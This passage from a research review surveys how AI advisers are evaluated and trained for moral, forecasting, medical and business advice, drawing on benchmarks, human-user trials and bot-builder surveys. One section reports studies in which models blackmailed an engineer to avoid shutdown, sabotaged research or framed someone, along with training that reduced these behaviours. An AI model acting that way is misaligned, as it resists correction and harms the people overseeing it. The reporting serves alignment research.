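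More general criteria are easier to meet, so scores would have risen even if the original criteria had been fair. Rewriting the criteria shows that the score depends heavily on how they are worded. I doubt the result means that Gemma 3 4B reasons about ethics nearly as well as Opus 4.6.

People don't get full marks either. Chiu and colleagues had experts write their best 500-word analyses of 30 dilemmas, and had another group argue as well as they could for the opposite conclusions. The two groups averaged 0.53 and 0.55, where 1 means satisfying every criterion. A model that misses many criteria may therefore be doing as well as an expert limited to 500 words. The similar scores suggest that the marking schemes don't favour one conclusion, and deliberately poor analyses did score significantly differently from good ones.

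Points found only in the models' schemes also outnumbered points found only in the philosophers' schemes by 2.26 to 1. Almost half of the models' extra points were about method or framing, such as connecting the reasoning to the conclusion. The philosophers had slightly more extra points about consequences, harm and benefit (917 to 878), and nearly twice as many about careers, money and reputation, which a person asking for advice might well care about most.

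### Treating equivalent cases alike

Consistency tests don't require agreement on the right answer. If rewording a question changes a model's answer about whether a promise is binding, at least one of the answers is wrong. Zhu and Lazar cite a 2026 study by Shaw and colleagues in which irrelevant emotional details shifted models' moral judgements by more than 30%, even in fairly clear cases. They also cite Cheung and colleagues (2025), who found amplified cognitive biases in models' moral decisions.

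Passing such a consistency test is much weaker evidence about a model's moral reasoning than failing it, because a model that always recommended calling the police would pass. Researchers also have to make a moral judgement about which details are irrelevant. A debtor's grief, for example, doesn't change what he owes, but it may be a good reason not to collect the money this week.

A scaffold could give a model the same dilemma in several wordings and warn the user when the answers differ. Resolving the disagreement would be harder than in forecasting, because "keep the promise" and "break it" can't be averaged the way probabilities can. Running the same test on successive models would show whether newer ones are more consistent, and a small team could afford to do it.

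### Grading arguments

Philosophers rarely settle a question, but people on both sides often agree about which arguments are important. *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2026) builds on this agreement to test whether a model rates critiques as experts do. It contains 951 critiques of short texts on subjects such as ethics, decision theory and the philosophy of mind. Experts rated each critique on how central its target was, how strongly it attacked that target, whether its claims were correct and how clear it was, then gave it an overall rating from 0 to 1.

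One of the texts is an argument meant to derive an "ought" from an "is". Its premises are that Aunt Dahlia thinks Bertie ought to marry Madeline and that Aunt Dahlia is never wrong about anything. Its conclusion is that Bertie ought to marry Madeline.

According to one critique, the first premise already contains an "ought". The experts rated this critique 0, 0 and 0.05, because the premise is only about what Aunt Dahlia believes, and anyone can report a belief without sharing it. Claude Opus 4 rated the same critique 0.9 and called it devastating. The critique that the experts rated close to 1 is about the second premise, which implies that people ought to do whatever Aunt Dahlia thinks they ought to do.

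Cooper and colleagues compared models on pairs of critiques of the same text. A model gets no penalty for ranking a pair in the experts' order. If it reverses the order, the penalty is the difference between the experts' ratings, so it is 0.8 for critiques rated 0.9 and 0.1, but only 0.1 for critiques rated 0.5 and 0.4. The table gives the average penalty, so lower is better.

| Judge | Average penalty |
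|---|---|
| Random ratings | 0.173 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.158 |
| GPT-4o | 0.146 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.127 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 0.090 |
| GPT-5 | 0.080 |

Random ratings get half the pairs wrong, so the average difference within a pair must be about 0.35. A judge that reversed about 23% of the pairs would get the same penalty as GPT-5, if its mistakes were spread evenly over easy and hard pairs.

Newer and larger models clearly did better here, with only a simple prompt. Extra reasoning hardly helped. Cooper and colleagues compared ten pairs of models, each with one version that used a "thinking" mode, reasoning at length before answering, and one that didn't. The thinking version did better in six pairs, worse in three and the same in one, and the differences were mostly small. They guess that developers train this mode mainly on mathematics and code, where answers are easy to check, and that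 the skill doesn't carry over to philosophy. That would fit Wei Dai's explanation of why philosophy lags. But the ten pairs included no OpenAI models, and OpenAI's reasoning models took three of the top four places, so training in reasoning may have helped them.

When the prompt included worked examples, models reasoned more thoroughly and avoided some, but not all, of their worst mistakes.

The test has two weaknesses as a training target. First, strong critiques are often long ones that the researchers wrote, and model-written critiques are disproportionately weak, so a judge could score well by recognising a style of writing. Second, Emery Cooper rated 946 of the 951 critiques, and the table measures agreement with her ratings alone. Other experts rated some of the same critiques and discussed large disagreements with her, which helps, but a model that shared her philosophical tastes would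 still have an advantage.

Recognising a good argument is also easier than inventing one. The model-written critiques were weak, which is slight evidence that models were worse at writing arguments than at judging them, although Cooper and colleagues deliberately included some critiques that had fooled their best AI judges. Tests of original philosophical argument, or of wise reasoning over a long conversation, seem to be much rarer than tests with a marking scheme.

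### Asking readers, and comparing models with ethicists

Reader ratings are the easiest measure to collect, but also the easiest for a model to raise by being persuasive. Zhu and Lazar cite two 2025 studies that compared models with human experts. Dillion and colleagues found that a language model rivalled an expert ethicist in perceived moral expertise. Kilov and colleagues found that, under favourable conditions, models' moral reasoning was rated at a human level or better, but that morally irrelevant factors could shift the models' judgements. A user's account of a family quarrel is full of such factors, so ratings from favourable conditions may overstate how well models reason in practice.

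In *ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification* (2025), participants considered whether to sacrifice one person to save five. ChatGPT's advice changed their judgements whether or not it included an argument, so the advice's influence on them is no evidence that its reasoning was good.

Readers' preferences also vary by subject. *How People Evaluate AI-, Expert-, and Peer-Style Financial Advice* (2026) reports that participants rated expert advice above AI advice on nine of ten measures. The gap was 0.47 standard deviations for readability but only 0.27 for overall quality. Participants in *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (2026) preferred the AI's advice, but neither kind of advice changed what they did when their choices carried real incentives. The researchers also asked whether the adviser had reassured participants about their original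 plan, which matters because people may like an adviser for agreeing with them.

These comparisons provide little evidence about whether model capability or elicitation is the main limit, because comparing one model with one ethicist doesn't show whether a newer model or a better prompt would do better. To test this, researchers would have to collect ratings of several models and several prompts on the same dilemmas. Even then, higher ratings might only mean that the advice had become more persuasive.

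### What training on moral advice changed

Anthropic found in 2025 that models sometimes behaved very badly in fictional dilemmas, for example by blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) tried to correct this in Claude Sonnet 4 with different kinds of training examples. The table shows how often the model misbehaved, averaged over tests of blackmail, research sabotage and framing someone for a crime.

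| Training examples | Tokens | Misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| The model resists temptations much like those in the tests | 30 million | 15% |
| The same, with more reasoning about ethics | about 30 million | 3% |
| The same, with more examples | 85 million | about 1% |
| The model advises a user who faces a dilemma | 3 million | about 1% |

Training on examples of good behaviour did little until the examples included good reasons for it. Examples of the model giving advice worked as well as the largest set with about 1/28 of the text, even though the user, not the model, faced the dilemma. The model trained on them also did better on a broader audit of its behaviour, while training on cases like the tests had not improved the audit results.

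The quality of the examples mattered a great deal. Claude Sonnet 4 wrote a first answer to each user and then rewrote it to fit the relevant part of Claude's constitution, Anthropic's statement of how its models should behave and why. Without the rewriting, misbehaviour was 19%. Since the model wrote and corrected its own examples, the improvement came from eliciting reasoning it could already do when given the right text, rather than from a stronger teacher.

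In another experiment, Kutasov and colleagues trained a model on documents about the constitution and on stories in which AI systems behave well. The training reduced its blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. In tests on smaller models, the benefits of such documents lasted through later reinforcement learning.

All of this concerns how models behave. Kutasov and colleagues could score that behavior because nearly everyone agrees that blackmailing an engineer is wrong. They didn't measure whether the models' advice got wiser, and a model that refuses to blackmail anyone may still give shallow advice about whether to report a friend's drinking to an employer.

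Seven months later, Lindsey wrote that alignment training often generalises poorly, and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow settings. This summarises a research team's experience, not a single experiment, but it covers more situations than three kinds of staged dilemma. Kutasov and colleagues report similar failures. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had trained on cases like the tests and almost never resorted to blackmail in them, but it misbehaved in unfamiliar situations far more often than later models. Claude Sonnet 4 also misbehaved more when the test scenario gave the AI a name other than Claude.

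The two accounts are largely compatible. Kutasov and colleagues give good evidence that training on examples with reasons generalizes further than training on examples without them, and Lindsey gives a reason not to assume that such training generalizes to everything. A team that fine-tunes a moral adviser on workplace dilemmas should test it on family dilemmas before claiming that it works more broadly. If the adviser has its own name and personality, the team should test that version too.

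Training can be quite routine when a benchmark exists. In Anthropic's *Automated researchers can reliably mitigate alignment failures* (2026), Claude worked alone on ten kinds of failure, including privacy violations, and improved the target benchmarks for all ten without reducing the models' general abilities. Anthropic notes that measuring success in this research is much harder than counting failures. Moral advice has the same difficulty, because it is easier to list things an adviser should never say than to recognise the best thing to say.

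### Where training signals could come from

Forethought suggests three sources of training data for work that has no agreed answers, one of which is a curated collection of expert judgements. Cooper and colleagues' dataset is a small example. It has 1,458 ratings, and a rating took 5 to 15 minutes for short texts, so the rating alone took about 120 to 365 hours, or more if many texts were long. A modest grant could pay for that much rating.

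The main doubt is whether the experts reward the right thing. Forethought thinks people are poor judges, in the moment, of whether a conceptual clarification really clarifies or is merely satisfying, so training on their approval could easily produce a more persuasive model. Cooper and colleagues' raters took their time, wrote down what each score meant and went back over disagreements. These precautions should reduce the problem, but they also make the data slow to collect.

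Researchers could also record their discussions as they work. The recordings would show objections, changes of mind, and wrong turns that finished papers mostly leave out. Cooper and colleagues keep a similar record. When raters change a rating after a discussion, they leave the old one in place and note the reason. But recordings don't show whether the researchers were right. A model trained to continue them could learn to sound like researchers in a good seminar, and someone would still have to mark which changes of mind were improvements.

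Self-play needs far less human time. Models would produce and criticise each other's arguments, and developers could turn more compute into more training, as they did with Go. But Go has a winner under fixed rules, while the winner of a philosophical debate is whoever convinces the judge. A debater can win with what researchers on AI debate call an obfuscated argument, which contains a mistake but is so long or tangled that the opponent can't locate it. Cooper and colleagues rate clarity partly for this reason. Forethought's condition for self-play is that its designers have good reason to think more compute would bring the models closer to the truth, and nobody has yet shown this for philosophy.

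### Whether data or the model is the limit

For moral advice, data and evaluation probably limit progress more than model capability does. Changing only the training examples cut Claude Sonnet 4's misbehaviour from 22% to about 1%, and changing only the wording of the criteria changed *MoReBench* scores more than replacing one leading model with another. To improve an AI adviser deliberately, a team needs to know whether a new version is better, and at present it can test this only for narrow parts of the adviser's job.

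The evidence on moral and philosophical reasoning is much weaker than the evidence on forecasting. Flat scores on *MoReBench* don't prove that newer models reason about ethics no better than older ones, because scores on a poor test could stay flat even if the models had improved a lot. Most of the numbers also depend on a language model as judge. Zhu and Lazar scored GPT-5.4 and other models using criteria that GPT-5.4 had rewritten.

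Models got much better at judging philosophical arguments between GPT-4o and GPT-5, without anyone fine-tuning them on Cooper and colleagues' ratings. This is the strongest evidence that AI wisdom tools are limited by model capability. Several generations of models have followed GPT-5, which came out in August 2025. Running the same test on them, with and without worked examples in the prompt, would show whether philosophical judgement is still improving in newer models and how much a small team can add by supplying examples.

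## Trials with human users: what the interface adds or loses

Most tests of forecasts, strategic advice and moral arguments score the model's output. But the user of a wisdom tool has to explain the problem, read the answer and decide what to do with it. Someone asking whether to leave a job may forget to mention the pension, or may get five suggestions and follow the worst one.

Researchers can measure this loss by scoring people working alone (H), the model given the task directly (M), and people using the model (T) on the same task. T − H is the tool's benefit to its users, and M − T is the amount lost between the model and the decision. If people score 40 alone and 50 with a model that scores 90 by itself, the tool adds 10 points, but 40 are lost. A better model might raise M to 95 while T stays at 50.

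Researchers need to test the model on its own to tell whether a poor result comes from the model or the interface. They also need a comparison group working without the tool to tell whether people would have been better off without it.

*Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) summarises a review by Vaccaro and colleagues of 106 experiments from 2020 to 2023. On average, people working with AI did worse than the person or the AI alone, whichever was better, although the studies from 2022 and 2023 showed no clear effect either way. Working together tended to hurt performance on decisions and improve it on creating content. The combination usually beat both when the person was better than the AI, and did worse than the AI alone when the AI was better. This is likely because people need some skill of their own to notice when the AI is wrong.

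### Where medical advice got lost

The clearest three-way comparison comes from medicine, where people must describe a messy situation and choose what to do, much as they would with a strategy or ethics tool. Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, gave 1,298 British adults written scenarios, such as a headache caused by bleeding around the brain. Participants chose among five levels of care, from staying at home to calling an ambulance, and named the conditions they suspected. Three groups each used one model: GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+. A control group used whatever they would use at home, mostly a search engine or a trusted health website.

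The models named a relevant condition 94.9% of the time and chose the right level of care 56.3% of the time when given the scenarios directly. People using the same models did so less than 34.5% and 44.2% of the time, respectively. The control group was no worse at choosing the level of care and clearly better at naming conditions, with 1.76 times the odds of naming a relevant one, which implies a rate of about 47%.

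In the transcripts, information was lost at two stages. The models mentioned a relevant condition in only 66% to 73% of cases when talking with users, so roughly 26 percentage points were lost by the time the model gave its advice. At least another 34 were lost between the advice and the user's answer.

Users caused much of the first loss by leaving out relevant information. In 16 of 30 transcripts that the researchers read closely, the first message gave only part of it, and the user added symptoms later in only seven of those 16. Some people asked narrow questions, such as whether stress could be the cause. The models were also inconsistent. Two users described the brain bleed in very similar words, and the model told one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

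Users did little better than if they had picked at random from the models' suggestions. The models named an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34% were correct. Of the conditions users gave in their final answers, 38.7% were correct.

The 95% figure overstates how much accuracy an interface could recover. Doctors wrote the scenarios, so the model received a complete description that few patients would give. An answer also counted as correct if any condition it listed was relevant. Participants listed only 1.33 conditions on average, so a model that listed more would have had more chances to be correct. Choosing the level of care has one right answer, so listing more gives no advantage, and the loss on that task was about 12 points.

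Bean and colleagues also tested two cheaper substitutes for human participants, and neither worked. Models' scores on medical exam questions were largely unrelated to how users did. Models playing patients named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, far more often than real people, and their results on each scenario had no relationship to real people's results. A small team can't count on simulated users to test whether its interface works. Real users needn't cost much. This trial paid participants £2.25 each, or about £2,900 in total.

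The data are from autumn 2024, and all three models are now old. Nobody seems to have repeated the trial with current models and real users. *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (2026) tested newer models on similar decisions. The models were right 63.6% of the time under exam-style instructions and 70.1% when the same problems were written as ordinary patient messages. Plain language evidently doesn't confuse these models, but no patients took part, so the study couldn't measure what people leave out or ignore.

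### A bad forecasting assistant that still helped

*AI-Augmented Predictions* (Schoenegger, Park and colleagues, 2024) reports the forecasting trial that Metaculus cites, which found a gain of 24% to 28%. In November 2023, 991 people recruited online forecast the year-end values of six quantities. Two groups had an assistant built on GPT-4 Turbo, without internet access. One assistant's prompt described the habits of superforecasters, while the other's told it to be overconfident and ignore base rates.

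The control group used DaVinci-003, a much weaker OpenAI model, with instructions not to make forecasts. The gain of 24% to 28% is therefore relative to people with a poor chatbot, and the two groups differed in both the model and what it was allowed to say. A weak model that gave numerical forecasts might have closed some of the gap. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026), a survey, also notes that the trial doesn't isolate what caused the improvement.

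The good assistant cut the average error by 24% and the bad one by 28%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The researchers also asked each assistant for its own forecasts. The table compares the errors in those forecasts with the errors of the people who used each assistant. Errors are measured in standard deviations of the control group's errors, so lower is better.

| Quantity | Good assistant's own forecast | Bad assistant's own forecast | Control users' error | Error with good assistant | Error with bad assistant |
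|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US transport share index | 6% too low | 13% too high | 0.89 | 0.66 | 0.41 |
| Migrants reaching Europe by sea | 20% too high | 471% too high | 0.71 | 0.34 | 0.68 |
| Bitcoin's computing power | 49% too low | 57% too high | 1.99 | 2.10 | 1.47 |
| Commercial flights in operation | 4% too low | 46% too high | 0.39 | 0.15 | 0.03 |
| AI papers published in a month | 55% too low | 322% too high | 0.68 | 0.30 | 0.47 |
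| Roubles per dollar | 15% too low | 70% too high | 0.67 | 0.54 | 0.78 |

The bad assistant's forecasts were worse than the good assistant's on all six questions, yet its users did better than the good assistant's users on three of them, so they can't simply have copied its numbers. Perhaps they took a rough idea of the scale from it and ignored anything absurd, which would already help someone who had never heard of Bitcoin's computing power. The assistants' answers also varied between conversations, so a single direct forecast is a rough guide to what users saw.

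Without the Bitcoin question, the good assistant reduced the error by 41% and the bad one by 29%, a statistically significant difference. Schoenegger and colleagues found this only after looking at the data, and with six questions, any one can change the ranking. The safer conclusion is that having a capable model that gave estimates helped these users more than the prompt did.

### The same business advice, with opposite results

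*The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance* (Otis, Clarke and colleagues, 2024) tested an AI adviser with 640 small business owners in Kenya, from poultry farmers to people running cybercafés. Half could ask a GPT-4 adviser questions over WhatsApp. The other half received a business guide that almost nobody used, so they were close to working alone.

*The Uneven Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Entrepreneurial Performance* found that, on average, the adviser had no detectable effect on revenue and profit. In the final figures, businesses that had been performing below the median before the trial did nearly 10% worse because of the adviser, while those above the median may have done over 15% better.

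Stronger and weaker owners asked similar questions and got similar advice. The adviser gave three to five suggestions per question, and the average owner received nearly two dozen. Weaker owners tended to act on generic suggestions, such as cutting prices or advertising more, which reduced their margins without bringing in enough customers. Stronger owners picked ideas that fitted their business. One cybercafé owner began renting out gaming accessories, and a car-wash owner introduced a detergent that customers wanted.

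Otis and colleagues attribute the difference to judgement. That is plausible, but the trial randomised who got the adviser, not which suggestions they followed. Weaker businesses may also have had less cash or tougher competition, which could have left even owners with good judgement few options besides cutting prices.

If judgement is the reason, the interface made the problem worse by giving users a long list of options. In MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *How AI Helps the Best and Hurts the Rest*, the researchers propose giving the tool the owner's accounts and information about competitors so that it can filter out advice that doesn't fit. They also propose adding checklists or warnings about tactics that destroy margins. A small team could build these features, but the trial didn't test them.

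Letting the model choose might not have worked in 2023 either. According to the article, when Anthropic later put Claude Sonnet 3.7 in charge of a small office shop, the model sold goods at a loss and gave some away. This is only one anecdote, but it is a reason not to assume that M would have been high. For open-ended business decisions, both the model and its users may have been the problem.

### Checking an AI consultant's answers

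Business owners can eventually judge advice by their profits, but someone who asks an AI about a point of law has to judge the answer by questioning the AI or looking things up. Recchia and colleagues tested how well people judge answers this way, using two-option questions on law, medicine and Lojban, an invented language.

In the first study, 192 people gave an answer, questioned GPT-3.5, and then answered again. The model was right on 75% of the questions when asked directly. Participants' accuracy rose from 55% to 71%, a big improvement but still significantly below the model's. They would have done better by copying its answer every time.

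Half of the participants had first read arguments, written by the model, for both answers. They weren't significantly more accurate overall, but they did better on the questions the model got wrong. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026), people discussed questions with others in a chat room or read arguments that two language models had prepared. People corrected their judgements through debate, but weaker AI models didn't. A moral or strategic adviser could easily show the case for both sides, which would probably help most when the adviser is mistaken.

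The second study gave people more time. It had 106 freelancers answer 48 questions each. For each question, they saw an answer from GPT-4, again right 75% of the time, and then researched online for about 20 minutes. Half also got a list of points to check, written by GPT-4. The lists didn't help, and experts judged only about 40% of the points likely to be useful to a layperson.

| Task | People alone | Model alone | People with the model |
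|---|---|---|---|
| Naming a relevant condition (Bean and colleagues) | about 47% | 94.9% | under 34.5% |
| Choosing the level of care (Bean and colleagues) | about 43% | 56.3% | under 44.2% |
| Questioning GPT-3.5 (Recchia and colleagues) | 55% | 75% | 71% |
| Researching GPT-4's answer online (Recchia and colleagues) | 73% | 75% | 74% |

After doing their own research, people were more confident in GPT-4's answer, even when it was wrong. Recchia and colleagues call this confirmation bias and think people may have taken support for any detail in the answer as support for its conclusion. A $15 bonus for each right answer didn't prevent it.

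The 73% for people alone in the last row comes from only ten people, who did the research without seeing an AI answer. Two of them got 90% and 88% right, better than all 106 people who had seen an AI answer, and two others were near the bottom. Seeing the AI's answer seems to have moved people's accuracy closer to the AI's, which helped the weaker researchers and held back the best.

Recchia and colleagues then tried to transfer the two best researchers' skill to a model. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on 72 records of how the two had worked, and had it write similar records for 362 new questions. GPT-4o then answered the questions using those records, but did no better than when asked directly. Another system, which broke answers into separate facts and checked each by web search, didn't help either.

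This is about the closest anyone has come to testing Leong's proposal to train models on people with good judgement, but it is a weak test. The model wrote its research records without doing any research, so it could imitate a careful person's notes but not find what that person would have found. It was also trained on 72 examples from two people, while the fine-tuning studies that improved forecasts mostly used thousands of questions. The result is a reason to doubt that a few dozen expert transcripts will improve an adviser, but it is weak evidence about larger collections.

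### Drafting statements for a group

Google DeepMind built the Habermas Machine, an AI mediator for small groups. Members write their opinions on a political question, and the machine drafts a statement meant to win the whole group's support. The members criticise the draft, and the machine revises it.

*AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler, Bakker and colleagues, 2024) reports trials with 5,734 people. Participants preferred the AI's statements to those of human mediators and rated them as clearer, more informative and less biased. Groups were also less divided after the AI mediation, but there was no such change when people only shared their opinions.

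The GovLab's *The Peacemaking Machine* reports that the machine ran on Chinchilla, a 2022 DeepMind model that was well behind the best models by the time the paper appeared. DeepMind improved it with successive rounds of human data, fine-tuning it on examples and training a reward model to predict which statements people would endorse. Here, an old model with good training data and a well-designed procedure was enough to beat people at the task.

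The design also avoids the problems Bean's patients had. Participants supply only their own opinions, which they know best, and they don't have to pick good advice out of a list. The statement succeeds if they endorse it, although a group can endorse a vague or mistaken statement. The trials compared the machine with human mediators, so they don't show whether a newer model with an ordinary prompt would have done as well. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation* notes that there is still relatively little empirical work on such tools.

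### Trials from 2026

More recent trials don't settle whether stronger models reduce the loss. *Human Capital, Not Model Benchmarks, Predicts Hybrid Intelligence in Forecasting* (2026) put 78 people into teams of three. Twelve teams forecast without AI, and 14 had access to one of four language models. Accuracy depended more on the people's own knowledge and skill than on their model's benchmark scores.

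That agrees with the Kenyan result, but the 14 teams were spread over four models, and three or four teams per model is too few to rank the models. The study also sorts users into those who adopted the model's answer, those who checked their own guess against it, and those who reasoned back and forth with it. Users weren't assigned these styles, and more skilled people tended to use different styles from less skilled people, so the study can't show that teaching someone a better style would improve their forecasts.

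In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), the best model alone beat novices with AI help on most tests. The exception was Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions, where novices with AI scored 27.8% and the best model alone scored 21.1%. People may add more when a question takes several attempts and some exploration. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) suggests novices may need better interfaces, because they can't always recognise a wrong answer or think of the right follow-up question.

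An interface can also affect what users learn. *Beyond Access* (2026) compared statistics students who used a chatbot with guidance, students who used one freely, and students who had none. The guided group did no better during practice, but it had the highest average on all three later quizzes, which students took without help. On the quiz with the largest gap, it led the free-use group by 16 points and the group without a chatbot by 23, though the 16-point gap could be due to chance. To learn whether its tool makes people wiser, and not only better informed while they use it, a team would have to test them again without it.

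Better forecasts don't always lead to better decisions. *Human-AI Collaboration for Estimating Scientific Replicability* (2026) describes a bakery where AI support made sales forecasts more accurate and reduced waste, but total sales fell. It also describes a large retail experiment in which automated forecasts did best over short, uncertain periods, while people using AI did best over longer, more stable ones.

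### When a better interface pays

An interface can recover only capability that the model already has. In Bean's trial, the models could name the condition, but users still didn't identify it. A stronger model than GPT-4o would have done little for someone who never mentioned the key symptom, unless it asked about that symptom. A tool could draw out missing symptoms by asking the questions a doctor would ask, and make its answer harder to miss by recommending one course of action instead of offering a list. Bean and colleagues didn't test such a tool, but for problems like this, a small team probably gains more from improving the interface than from waiting for a new model.

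Better models help most when they take over part of the user's job. If a model asks for missing facts or reads the owner's accounts itself, the interface has less to fix. In forecasting, good bots are already more accurate than the general public, so a company that only needs a probability can use the bot's number directly. Asking an employee to revise that number could easily make it less accurate.

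The benefit of adding a person also shrinks as models improve. An earlier study, by Bowman and colleagues in 2022, had found that people using a model beat both the model and people alone. When Recchia and colleagues reanalysed its data, they found that on factual questions, people who kept the conversation going past one exchange did worse. A simple rule may explain much of the gain: answer the questions you know, and copy the model on the rest. If a person knows a share k of the answers, and the model is equally accurate on all the questions, then

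T = k + (1 − k) × M

and the gain over the model alone is

T − M = k × (1 − M)

Someone who knows 20% of the answers adds 5 percentage points to a model that is right 75% of the time, but only 1 to a model that is right 95% of the time.

People can improve the estimates of a model that forecasts better than they do if their mistakes differ from the model's. Suppose the model's typical error is 10 and the person's is 20. Mixing in a little of the person's estimate reduces the error only if the correlation between their errors is below 10/20, or 0.5. If a new model's typical error is 5, the correlation has to be below 0.25. An employee who knows about an unannounced contract could meet that condition, but someone who has read the same news as the model probably couldn't.

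Specialised products don't always beat a better general model. Dennstädt's article *Medicine*, for the news site heise, describes a comparison in which general models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic outperformed two specialised clinical tools, OpenEvidence and UpToDate Expert AI. A product whose main advantage is how it questions its users is less likely to be overtaken by general models than one whose main advantage is its medical knowledge.

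A stronger model is less likely to make the interface unimportant for moral and strategic advice, because users can't check the answer against an outcome and often have to make the decision themselves. High ratings from readers of moral advice are weak evidence here, because those readers didn't have to describe the problem or live with the decision. A useful trial would use participants' own dilemmas, vary the model and the interface separately, and ask participants months later what they did and whether they would do it again.

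## Builder surveys and project records: what scaffolding costs

Metaculus asks developers who enter its bot tournaments how they built their bots, how many hours they worked and what each forecast cost. For autumn 2025, it had 39 replies, 29 of them from developers who had won prize money. For spring 2026, it analysed the 48 replies from developers whose bots had competed in the main tournament.

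### Methods that went with higher scores

The table gives the correlation between four features of a bot and its score.

| Feature | Autumn 2025 | Spring 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Hours of development | 0.08 | 0.32 |
| Number of research sources | 0.42 | 0.19 |
| Limiting how extreme a forecast can be | 0.48 (winners only) | −0.03 |
| Calculating base rates explicitly | 0.38 (winners only) | 0.02 |

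In the autumn, seven of the top 15 winners limited their extreme forecasts, compared with four of the other 14. Limiting them looked like good advice, since one confident mistake can wipe out a season of gains, but the sample was very small and the relationship had vanished by spring. Six of the top 15 used base rates in the autumn, compared with one of the other 14.

The figures for hours changed in the other direction. In the autumn, some of the top ten bots had taken less than 40 hours to build, and others more than four months of full-time work. The spring correlation of 0.32 suggests extra hours help. But with samples this small, the true autumn correlation could be anywhere from about −0.2 to 0.4, and the spring one from about 0 to 0.6, so the two results are compatible.

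Four of the 33 features in the spring survey, including hours, had a p-value below 0.05, but none remained significant after correction for the number of tests. If the tests were independent, four or more p-values would fall below 0.05 about 8% of the time even if no feature mattered.

The spring survey also over-represents winners, because developers had to fill it in to collect a prize. Winners made up 62% of respondents, compared with 28% of all the developers who took part. If the first 40 hours of work decided whether a bot won anything and later hours added nothing, a survey answered mostly by winners would show little relationship between hours and score, even though the first 40 hours were essential. There was some sign of this in the autumn, when most developers who won nothing had put in very little time and everyone who reported 80 hours or more won a prize.

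The developers' answers are also self-reported, and a method will look useless if most of them use it badly. Developers with more money may run more calls, use better models and fine-tune, so a correlation with any one of these could be due to the others.

### What developers regretted

In *Strategy advice from AI forecasting bot makers*, 37 developers from the spring tournament give advice to others. Several regretted adding things to their bots. One developer's bot had come 20th in the autumn with two search services and three model calls. For spring, the developer added recalibration, blended in the human crowd's forecasts, ran more searches and made the bot refuse to forecast when it had found too little information. The bot dropped to about 63rd. The field had also grown and improved, so the additions may not explain the whole drop, but the developer had never tested them one at a time.

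Another developer began with 13 model roles, including a proponent, an opponent and several analysts, and ended up with two models and a fixed formula for combining their forecasts. This developer reported that replacing GPT-4o with GPT-5.2 made a bigger measurable difference than any change to the prompt. But a third developer, who switched to a newer model, Claude Opus 4.6, halfway through the season, blamed the model's overconfidence for a poor result.

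Ordinary bugs caused some of the worst losses. Metaculus describes an open-source bot that lost 80 points on one question because it confused the units, and about 150 more by missing ten questions. In spring, 66 points separated ninth place from tenth. One developer found that about two-thirds of the money had gone on practice questions that didn't count. That developer's bot also once used up its daily budget on about four questions, because of one expensive model, and then answered 50% on all the others.

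These accounts are mostly recollections, since many of the developers lacked the resources to run careful comparisons. They are useful as a list of things to test, and they suggest that a small team should get a simple bot working reliably before trying anything more elaborate.

### Hobbyists and the price of a forecast

According to Metaculus' *FutureEval spring results*, seven of the top ten bot makers in spring 2026 were hobbyists, including two of the top three. Hobbyists and students also took the top three places among outside developers in the second quarter of 2025, just ahead of the start-ups.

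Hobbyists do well partly because there are many of them. If a hundred hobbyists and five companies enter a tournament, a lucky hobbyist is likely to finish near the top. *Helpful vs. Harmful Complexity for Forecasting* suggests another reason: a start-up may enter a cheap bot that it fully controls, while an individual can pick the most accurate model. A start-up's tournament result may therefore understate what it could build.

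The work can also pay well. Metaculus says the developer who won its tournament in the last quarter of 2024 spent 15 to 40 hours and earned $9,500, or about $240 to $630 an hour. That tournament had 44 entrants and the spring 2026 one had 173, so new entrants can't count on a similar return. Metaculus' *FutureEval* (2026) puts the total prize money at $175,000 a year.

Running a bot costs little. In the autumn survey, the top 15 winners spent about $1.40 per question and the other winners about $0.50. Winners made about 28 model calls per question, while developers who won nothing made seven. At $1.40 per question, forecasting all 297 scored questions in the spring tournament would cost $416. Metaculus also gives entrants free credits from OpenAI and Anthropic. Higher spending may have improved forecasts, but the correlation between cost and score in spring was only 0.17.

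A bot can cost far less than this. In *Deploying a Forecasting Bot*, a developer measured the cost of Metaculus's template bot at $0.109 per question and cut it to $0.004 with cheaper models and shorter reasoning. The developer expected worse forecasts and accepted them in exchange for cheaper experiments. The $8 that Astral Codex Ten paid for one FutureSearch forecast is a retail price for a long research report, so it is a poor guide to what the model calls cost.

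Fine-tuning costs more and can easily go wrong. *Scaffolding vs reinforcement finetuning for AI forecasting* describes one attempt that took $1,670 and about 35 hours of engineering, then did worse than the Metaculus baseline on 35 questions. That is a small sample, so the result could be luck. But the developer had rewarded accuracy and good reasoning, not good research, and thought afterwards that testing scaffolds on past questions would have been a better use of the time.

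### What forecasting start-ups add

Mantic adapts models made by other companies. Tech.eu's *Mantic which claims to forecast global events emerges from stealth* (2025) reports that Toby Shevlane, a former Google DeepMind researcher, founded it with Ben Day in 2024 and that it raised $4 million in 2025. CNA's *AI startup Mantic raises $25 million for superhuman forecasting* (2026) reports a much larger round a year later. Mantic runs its system on past events, grades the forecasts and changes the system accordingly. One of the new investors is Thinking Machines, which had already published Mantic's fine-tuning study on its site.

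Preseen has put much of its effort into data. Agarwal (2026) explains in *Better Forecasts, Better Decisions* why he led its seed round. One of its two founders, Veniamin Veselovsky, spent months building programs that collect government statistics, procurement records, satellite images and diplomatic flight patterns. Separate agents work from these records, and the system combines their estimates. Agarwal says the system detected unusual Russian flights in December 2025, before any published report mentioned them. With a better general model, someone would still have to collect this data.

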